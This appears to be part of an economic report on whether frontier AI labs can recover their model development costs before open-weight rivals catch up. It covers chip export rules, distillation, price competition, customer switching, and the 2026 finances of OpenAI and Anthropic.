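In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow within a few years. Models have improved a lot since then. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, the rate Mozilla measured, it grew about 2.7-fold over the next eight months.

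But followers can also use AI, either by running an open-weight model that is a few months old or by paying for the leader's own product. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if its internal models are much better than anything on sale, or if AI research takes so much chip time that only the richest labs can run enough copies of a model.

### Access to advanced chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that limits these rentals too, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau wants to bring remote use into line with the controls on shipments.

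Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing speed. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

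Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model were two months behind the frontier at release, going from a release every six months to one a year would increase the average lag of its latest model from five months to eight. Less computing would probably also make each model weaker at release. If the gap in computing grew from 10-fold to 30-fold and distillation still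 made up for a factor of four, the formula would give a lag of 10.5 months instead of 4.8.

Four years of export controls have not had such a large effect, though Chinese labs could rent chips abroad during that time. They may now smuggle more chips, divide their work among small unconnected data centres, switch to Chinese chips or find more efficient designs. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with two to three trillion.

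The policy may not last either. The US government issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The November rule formally scrapped most of that system and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between the US and China was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because China would need time to produce more chips of its own. It was much less certain about the years after that.

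American companies that publish open-weight models can buy as many chips as before. The rule may help American labs, but it takes customers away from some chip owners. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand.

### Limits on distillation

Labs try to prevent distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting how much a customer can extract and hiding some of a model's reasoning. Their terms of service also forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. These terms may deter an ordinary business, but not a company that opens accounts under false names. An American lab would also find it hard to enforce a court judgment in China.

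The technical measures may be starting to work. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times's sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American labs and the US government tightening their controls at the same time. But one anonymous source's explanation for a delay of a few months doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed.

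Distillation is difficult to stop completely because it needs so little text. DeepSeek used 4 billion tokens to distil R1, which is equivalent to 400,000 exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or about 17 exchanges for each of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported. If Anthropic had blocked 97% of MiniMax's exchanges, MiniMax would still have collected nearly 400,000. Long agentic tasks probably require more data, but a lab can also distil from a strong open-weight model without an account.

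Lambert doesn't expect changes in distillation to decide the balance between open and closed models, since models now learn more from trial and error than from a teacher model. The formula suggests a larger effect. If distillation contributed a factor of two instead of four, the lag would rise from 4.8 to 8.4 months, or to 12 months without distillation. Which view is right depends on how much the Chinese labs rely on distillation, which they have not disclosed.

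### Who pays for free models

The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it, but competition among hosts keeps the model's price near the cost of serving it, leaving little money for the next training run. Lambert therefore expects the contest to depend largely on "economic staying power". In mid-2026 he predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly by the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, the first list-price rise for an open model in Mozilla's records. The increase may be an early sign of financial pressure.

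*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choice between open and closed as a two-period game. A developer sets a fee and decides how much to share, and another company builds a product on its model. In the second period, that company can switch to a newcomer's model. Sharing makes the original model easier to build on but also makes a later switch easier.

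If the customer learns little that applies only to the original model, it will probably leave. The developer then does best by sharing everything and charging a high fee while it can. If this learning matters more, the developer shares less to keep the customer. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use and can share more again, because the customer's experience with the model discourages it from leaving. On this account, a developer decides how open to be for business reasons and will revise that decision as competition changes.

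Meta has changed its mind several times about whether to give its models away. It released its Llama models for free, but changed course after spending $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without publishing the parameters. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) covers that release and Mark Zuckerberg's case for American open models. In October Meta released a much larger open model, Muse Spark Open, but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). As long as Meta keeps its best model closed, it can decide how far its free models trail its paid ones.

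Amazon moved towards openness on 1 December when it released Ergo, an open-weight model. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that customers had asked for such a model from an American provider. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026), on the Chinese site ifeng. The job that costs $1.50 on Claude Fable 5.1 and 45 cents on Kimi K3 would cost 13 cents on Ergo.

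Amazon doesn't need to recover the cost of training Ergo from the model, because it earns money by renting out computing. Anyone can download Ergo, but its fastest mode runs on Amazon's own chips. That mode produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 in the standard version (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A company with this motive could keep publishing models even if the Chinese labs ran out of money, though it might accept a longer lag behind the best closed models. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, worth $60.6 billion in February 2026, also gives it a reason not to undercut those models.

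Governments could restrict free releases of models, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Lambert thinks a ban would be impossible to implement because another country would eventually train and publish a similar model.

### The case for models as a utility

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that open-weight models have already removed the leading labs' advantage. In this view, inference becomes infrastructure, like electricity, and the profits go to companies that run models cheaply or build products with them. OpenAI used less computing power in the initial stage of training for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and improved GPT-5 in later stages. The paper takes this as proof that a lead no longer requires enormous training runs. It also expects governments to prefer models they hold themselves, because no supplier can withdraw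 them.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes a similar threat. Most corporate work doesn't need the most capable model, so cheap Chinese models could turn the leading American models into expensive niche products.

Lambert agrees that a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. But he argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. He thinks open models will most likely stay six to nine months behind. In his view, they could take the lead only through a fundamental advance, such as a 100-fold fall in the cost of training, and that advance is most likely to come from China because its labs share so much.

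The GPT-5 example is weaker than it looks, because the later stages of training and the experiments behind them also need a lot of compute. Still, a lag of a few months is compatible with either view. The two sides disagree mainly about whether enough customers will pay extra for capabilities that will be cheap within a year.

### How long the barriers could last

The table lists the barriers by how long they are likely to last, longest first. The durations are judgements based on the evidence above, and the figure for AI-assisted research is the least certain.

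| Barrier | How long it could plausibly last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training and experiments | All five years of a typical loan | A company with a similar budget gives away an equally good model |
| Feedback from users | Three to five years | Customers move to other models and take their feedback with them |
| AI that speeds up research | One to five years | Rivals get AI that is nearly as useful for research |
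| Access to advanced chips | Two to three years | A change of policy, smuggling or better Chinese chips |
| Lack of money for open releases | One to two years | Cloud companies and chip makers pay for free models |
| Limits on distillation | About a year | Rivals evade the safeguards or distil from open-weight models |
| Unpublished methods | Less than a year for each method | Rivals work out the method or hire someone who knows it |

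Even if a barrier to copying lasts five years, each model stays ahead only until followers match it. If followers could no longer use distillation at all and the gap in computing widened to 30-fold, the formula gives a lag of about 18 months, roughly as long as open-weight models took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lab with a five-year lease would then need four successive leading models to stay ahead until its last payment, or 13 if the lag were 4.8 months.

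## Why customers still pay more for leading models

A leading model helps a lab pay its rent only if customers will pay more for it than for the alternatives, and so far many do. Software developers use Vercel's AI Gateway to send requests to models from many labs. In July 2026, its customers spent 65% of their money on Anthropic's models, which supplied 30% of their tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). But those customers also care about price. Open-weight models handled more than half of their tokens in August, up from less than a tenth in December 2025.

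### Competition between identical products

The standard theory of price competition comes from Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two companies sell the same model, and each spends $2 to supply a million tokens. If one charges $5, the other can take all its customers by charging $4.90. The first then gains by charging $4.80, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $2. Two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost if buyers see no difference between them and can switch freely, and each seller has enough chips to serve everyone. When chips are scarce, even identical products can sell above cost.

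Companies that host the same open-weight model come closest to these conditions, because they all run the same parameters. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, the marketplace for developers, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They counted 90 companies serving models in December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024, and most of the newcomers served open-weight models. Weighted by use, hosts changed the price of an open-weight model in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. But hosts of the same open-weight model charged widely different prices, and faster ones tended to charge more.

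Competition is weaker when products differ. Differentiation is vertical when everyone agrees that one product is better, and horizontal when buyers prefer different products because their needs differ. Either kind lets a seller charge more than its rivals without losing every customer.

*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents a theory in which a small lead in capability is enough for the best lab to undercut its rivals and take the whole market. On OpenRouter in 2025, however, the largest lab usually had between a quarter and half of all tokens, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. Demirer and colleagues also found that no model led in every kind of work, which suggests that how well a model suits the task matters as well as its overall quality.

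### When a 90% discount doesn't win the buyer

Suppose an open-weight model does the job that costs $1.50 on Claude Fable 5.1 for 15 cents but fails more often, and each failure costs the buyer $30 of staff time to find and fix. The failure rates below are invented.

| | Leading model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 15% |
| Average cost of failures per job | $1.50 | $4.50 |
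| Total cost per job | $3.00 | $4.65 |

The buyer should choose the leading model here, and should do so even if the open-weight model were free. In general, the leading model is worth its higher price if:

Extra price < extra failures avoided × cost of a failure

The leading model costs $1.35 more per job and fails on 10 fewer jobs in every 100, so it is the better choice when a failure costs more than $13.50. A company that uses a model to sort emails, where a mistake might cost $1, would do better with the cheaper model.

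The same formula gives the most the lab can charge this buyer for the leading model, which is $3.15 at these failure rates. If a new open-weight model failed 7% of the time instead of 15%, that limit would drop to 75 cents, half the current price, even though the leading model was no worse.

A buyer with a cheap and reliable way to detect failures can do better by sending every job to the open-weight model first and passing the 15% that fail to the leading one. If the leading model fails only on jobs that the open-weight model also fails, the total cost is about $1.88 per job. The leading lab then receives 60% of the spending on models, although it handles only about 13% of the tokens.

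Small differences in reliability also grow over long tasks. If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of 50-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes only 36%. The difference is usually smaller in practice because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. Still, the growing difference is one reason companies pay more for agents than for short answers.

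Buyers should therefore choose different models depending on how much a failure would cost them. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article on Alex Smolin's research, predicts that users who value AI less will take cheap open models, while those who value it more will stay with premium ones. The closed lab's best response is to cut prices for users in the middle, who are the most likely to leave or to split their work between open and premium models.

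### The discount on open-weight models

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, adjusting for their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, their age, their developer and the length of text they could handle. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 94%.

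Despite this discount, closed models handled most of the tokens in 2025. According to the study's summary, the open-weight share was consistently below 30%, but in its weekly data the share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The researchers attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast coding model. Some of the buyers who left open-weight models were therefore switching to another cheap model, not paying for the best one available.

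Leading models lost their position quickly. None of the ten most used models of December 2025 had been on sale in February. Together they had about 30% of the tokens in September and about 60% in December. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while rival models lost little. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new use instead. An earlier paper, Fradkin (2025), found the same two patterns and found that new models gained most of their users within weeks.

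This is encouraging for a lab that keeps improving its models, because its customers tend to move to its next model before they consider a rival's. But a lab that misses a generation could lose those customers just as fast.

Buyers also differ in how much capability they want. In late 2025, the models programmers used had an average index score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for the models used for translation. The best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. High stakes don't guarantee a high price, since users paid 16 cents per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, though a few large customers may skew the averages in smaller categories.

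In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It puts the open-weight discount at about 90% and the fall in the price of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. According to extracts in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms used the falling prices to buy better models. The median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 between January and the end of 2025, while the average price per token stayed fairly stable. So the better models they bought were mostly still well below the best.

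OpenRouter's customers are mainly start-ups and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent use. The marketplace handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, according to Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu. Its data exclude chatbot subscriptions and purchases made directly from labs. Its users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers.

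### How buyers respond to lower prices

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in price. If it is above one (ignoring the minus sign), a price cut brings in enough extra sales to raise revenue. If it is below one, a price cut lowers revenue, and if it is exactly one, revenue stays the same.

Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of 1.11 for customers choosing between companies that host the same open-weight model. They compared these hosts on the same day, which removes differences in quality. A host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more. Many of those extra sales would come from other hosts, so each would gain less if they all cut prices together. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore smaller, probably below one, which means a general price cut would reduce total spending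 in the short run. OpenRouter also directs some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response comes from its software.

Companies find new uses for cheap models over time, which the daily comparisons can't capture. AI Gateway's volume grew 59% in July 2026 while the average price fell 13.6%. Most of that growth can't be a simple response to the lower price, but some may be a response to price cuts months earlier.

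*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, examines competition between open and closed models more directly, using 27 weeks of data to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely moved, so Lisk grouped models by developer and price tier and tracked each group's average price. When one group's price rises by 10%, use of another group of the same type (open or closed) rises by about 1.3%, while use of a group of the other type rises by less than 0.1%.

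This evidence suggests that cheap open-weight models compete mainly with each other, as do closed models. But a group's average price also falls when its users switch to a cheaper model within it, which makes it hard to isolate how users respond to price. The data also end just before open-weight models began to gain share rapidly.

Lisk's average elasticity for a group's own price is 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market. If the lower figure is right, labs could earn more by raising prices, since sales would fall by a smaller percentage than prices rose. Tunguz (2025) also found that demand responds weakly to price, and concluded that closed labs have pricing power in critical applications. Labs may be holding prices down to win customers, and TSE interprets the simple per-token prices they charge developers as a choice of growth over immediate profit.

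### Savings that buyers pass up

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for an average of 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and over 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost six times as much as open models on average, though their benchmark scores were only about 10% higher. Some customers used a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Moving that work to the open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%.

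Nagle and Yue estimate that this would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions. They scaled up all these totals from a marketplace that they say handles just under 1% of AI inference, so the figures are rough.

The saving would be lost revenue for labs, so it matters why customers don't switch. Nagle and Yue suggest the cost of switching, trust in a brand, lack of information and reluctance to use foreign models, but can't tell how much each contributes. The closed models may also have been better at the customers' actual work. Open-weight models' weaker results on private tests support this explanation, and in the example above a 10-point difference in failures outweighed a 90% discount. If so, customers who switched would have spent some of the $24.8 billion on correcting mistakes.

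### What labs sell besides the model

Programmers usually use a model through a coding tool such as Claude Code. The tool selects which files the model sees, lets it run programs, returns the error messages and asks for permission before risky steps. A lab that builds both the tool and the model can adjust each to suit the other. In July 2026 Anthropic received more than 80% of what AI Gateway's customers spent on coding agents, while DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens.

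That lead doesn't depend on contracts or technical barriers, at least on AI Gateway, where changing models takes one line of code. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for three weeks. After the model returned on 1 July, its daily volume soon recovered to almost exactly its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. New customers evidently wanted the model enough to adopt it straight after an interruption, though many earlier customers had apparently managed without it.

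A company that switches models may have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and get approval from its security and legal staff. Suppose this costs $150,000 and the new model is 87% cheaper. A company that spends $10,000 a month on AI needs 17 months to recover the cost, by which time both models will be obsolete. One that spends $1 million a month recovers it in about five days. Large users therefore have the most reason to switch, and more companies will have reason to do so as they use more AI.

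Purchasing departments tend to favour suppliers they have already approved. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so many companies can add Claude to an existing cloud contract. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 78% of chief information officers at large companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

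Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Azure using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with one model. The researchers interpret the firms' use of other models as experimentation. However, Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time and none of Anthropic's, so its customers had few alternatives. Fradkin found that app developers on OpenRouter, who could choose from hundreds of models, commonly used several.

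Security concerns can favour either closed or open-weight models. Some companies don't want to send data to a Chinese lab or an unfamiliar host. But a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, which no closed lab allows in the same way. American companies use Chinese models despite concerns about them. Chinese models have made up at least 30% of business token use on OpenRouter every week since February 2026, according to *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026), which draws on a CNBC investigation.

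### Is the premium only slow adjustment?

Pessimists can argue that buyers pay more for leading models because they have been slow to switch to cheaper ones. Steam power and electricity took 40 years or more to spread through the economy, and computers about 25, because companies had to reorganise their work around them. In extracts published in asator's *KI ist anders*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis expect AI to spread faster because its users need little new equipment, but they still see slow organisational change as an obstacle. If habit and paperwork explain the premium, it should shrink as companies test cheaper models and software tools begin to support all of them.

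Use of open-weight models grew very quickly on AI Gateway in 2026. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) provides the June figures. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) provide the August figures.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Change in average price per token |
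|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | – |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About 0% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | −13.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% | −23.2% |

Companies that serve these models or route requests to them have grown as the models have. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue reached an annual rate of $140 million in July after growing 29% a month for four months. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, so its customers were spending perhaps $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year. In early December, only two of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and those two models handled about 12% of the top ten's tokens.

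These shares understate the closed labs' position because the market was growing so fast. Total spending on AI Gateway rose 37% in July, so spending on closed models rose by about 30% even though their share fell. Claude Opus 5.5 alone processed 9.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of December, about as many as all 53 models in Lisk's data processed in a week of February.

The premium per token didn't shrink either. Based on the shares in the table, a token from a closed model cost about 6 times as much as one from an open-weight model in July and 7.8 times as much in August. Vercel found that Anthropic's tokens went from 3.4 times the average price of other labs' tokens in June to 4.4 times in July. If buyers had been paying for Anthropic's models out of habit, they should have resisted a widening gap, especially on a service where they could leave so easily. But these averages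 partly reflect which models people chose, and Vercel values all use at list prices, which ignores private discounts.

Customers did respond to price when they chose models for simpler work. AI Gateway's average price fell in July entirely because customers changed which models they used. Three in five of the larger teams moved at least a quarter of their use to different models that month. About a quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, often because they had switched from very cheap models to more expensive ones.

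The evidence therefore suggests that customers still pay more for leading models because they are slow to switch in routine work, which accounts for most of the tokens, and because the models are better for coding and other agents, which bring in much of the money. Closed labs now face competition from open-weight models for agents. Nearly all the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 can carry out long tasks. Customers paid more than 11 times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek's, so they were choosing them for quality as well as price.

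Larger companies have barely begun to switch to open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that only about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's AI Gateway used one in June. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expects more to follow as coding tools begin to work with any model. Closed labs can earn more while losing share only if the market grows fast enough. Given August's fall in price and shift in spending, total token use had to rise by about 38% in a month to keep spending on closed models level.

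## Whether a lab can recover a model's cost before rivals match it

A lab with a five-year lease pays part of its rent with investors' money unless its models, on average, earn back what they cost to develop. Much of the development cost is for chip time. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing.

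### The break-even calculation

Whether a model pays for itself depends on its development cost, its monthly gross profit while it is ahead, the length of its lead, and how fast the profit falls once rivals match it. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers. If the profit halves every h months after the lead ends, the model earns this much over its life:

Total gross profit = monthly profit × (lead in months + 1.44 × h)

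The 1.44 is 1 ÷ ln 2, which comes from adding up a profit that shrinks steadily at that rate.

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns a profit of $1 billion a month during a four-month lead, which is slightly less time than open-weight models have recently needed to catch up. If the profit stops on the day a rival catches up, the lab recovers $4 billion and loses $2 billion. If the profit instead falls gradually from that day, halving every four months, the model earns another $2.9 billion in the first four months, $1.4 billion in the next four, and about $5.8 billion in all. The total profit is then about $9.8 billion, and the lab recovers its cost six and a half months after the release.

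The table gives the total gross profit, in billions of dollars, for other leads and rates of decline. The lab recovers the model's cost wherever the figure is above 6.

| Lead | Profit stops at once | Halves every 2 months | Halves every 4 months | Halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.0 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| 8 months | 8.0 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 16.7 |

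An extra month of lead is worth $1 billion, but an extra month on the half-life of profit after rivals match the model is worth $1.44 billion. A lab with a two-month lead whose customers leave slowly earns more than a lab with a four-month lead whose customers leave twice as fast. With a four-month lead, the model breaks even if its profit takes at least six weeks to halve. Whether a model recovers its cost therefore depends on both the replication lag and how fast profit decays after the match, and the decay can matter more.

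The calculation leaves out the growth of the market and the cost of borrowing. It also counts every customer who leaves a model as lost to the lab, although many move to the same lab's next model. Those moves reduce the old model's profit without reducing the lab's total, so the new model should be judged by how much more the lab earns with it than it would have earned from the old one.

### How fast the profit falls

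No lab publishes its profit by model, but Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing gives indirect evidence. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

Growth makes the tail look shorter than it is, because each new model sells into a larger market than the last. Suppose a lab releases models at regular intervals and each has a four-month lead. If the lab's total revenue were steady, a share of 80% would mean a model's revenue halves about every two months after its lead ends. If total revenue grew by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026, a half-life of about four months would produce nearly the same share. The model in the example would pay for itself in both cases, though only narrowly in the first.

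*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a model version loses 3.2 log points of value a year, which implies a half-life of 2.6 months. At that rate, the example model earns $7.8 billion if the decline starts after a four-month lead, but only $3.8 billion, less than its cost, if the decline starts on the day of release.

Profit can also fall more slowly than revenue, since old models get cheaper to serve. FutureSearch, a research company, had predicted that labs' margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It later found that the average margin across all models did, but margins on the newest models did not. The average rose because of deals with large companies and a shift by customers towards cheaper, older models. A model that has lost its lead may therefore earn a better margin on each sale than its replacement, even if it sells much less.

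### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt to apply this kind of test to a real model, and revised their figures in March 2026. They compared OpenAI's earnings while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, with its research spending in the four months before the release.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue over the four months | $6 billion |
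| Cost of serving users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | About $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration, excluding research | About $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | About $5 billion |

GPT-5 thus earned back about 40% of its development cost before OpenAI replaced it. At $0.5 billion a month, it would have needed another six months to recover the rest, for a total of ten. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or roughly $1.2 billion. The researchers left this payment out because it divides the profit between the two companies without changing the total, but it still reduces the cash OpenAI has for rent.

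Both the revenue and the cost in this comparison are debatable. The revenue covers everything OpenAI sold in those months, including older models such as GPT-4o, because the company doesn't report sales by model. The comparison therefore counts late sales of older models toward GPT-5 but omits GPT-5's own later sales, which are probably larger because OpenAI has grown since. The $5 billion cost leaves out earlier work on the reasoning models that led to GPT-5, but it includes experiments that will help later models.

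Even with GPT-5.2 included, the GPT-5 family's gross profit fell short of its development cost. GPT-5.2 added roughly $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, bringing the family's total to about $4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues put the family's development cost at more than $7 billion by then, and thought that three more months of sales might make up the difference.

Serving free users makes it much harder for OpenAI to recover a model's cost. In 2025 they used 40% to 50% of the computing that OpenAI devoted to serving its models. Serving paying users cost about $4.5 billion, against revenue of $13.1 billion, so without free users the gross margin would have been about 66% instead of 33%. OpenAI could raise its profit by limiting free use, but free use is also its main form of marketing, and people who lost access could go to Google or a Chinese lab. *OpenAI Is Sustaining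 Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and that by August they were earning $1 billion a year at the current rate.

### Revenues and losses in 2026

Both leading labs have grown enormously since then, but only Anthropic has come close to covering its costs. OpenAI's figures below come from reports of what it told investors, chiefly 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's come from its amended filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The adjusted results exclude share-based pay, and Anthropic's also exclude certain charitable charges.

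| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.2 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |
| Operating result including those costs | – | About −$13.5 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

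OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second. If its costs stayed at the third-quarter level, it would need about $84 billion of revenue a year to break even before share-based pay. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. Even a flat rate would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, a quarter more than in the third, because sales rose during the summer. But OpenAI would still need further growth or large spending cuts to break even.

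The third-quarter rebound depended on new products. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors demand had picked up for its newer models and for business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits "aggressive price cuts".

Anthropic has felt some of that pressure. It estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the lower prices and discounts reduced its growth by roughly a tenth.

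The high price of renting chips hurt Anthropic far more. It spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, though it doesn't say how much more. If multi-year contracts had supplied the same capacity for a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and reported an operating profit of $1.1 billion. The other main cause of the loss was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. A lender whose loan depends on chip rents has little reason to mind that rents were high that quarter.

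The much larger net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its rent. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and these became a larger liability as the company's value rose.

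Gross margins are harder to determine. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, computing cost $5.6 billion, which left 52% of revenue. The title of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure. An 85% margin on the same quarter's revenue would allow only $1.7 billion of costs, so the 85% figure must exclude most of the computing, presumably the part for training and research.

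### Counting sales through partners

Anthropic's revenue looks larger than OpenAI's partly because the two companies count sales made through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the full amount of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $20, and the lab spends $40 on serving the requests. Under gross counting, the lab records revenue of $100, costs of $60 and a profit of $40, for a margin of 40%. Under net counting, it records revenue of $80, costs of $40 and the same $40 profit, for a margin of 50%. The counting method changes the reported revenue and margin, but not the money available for rent or research.

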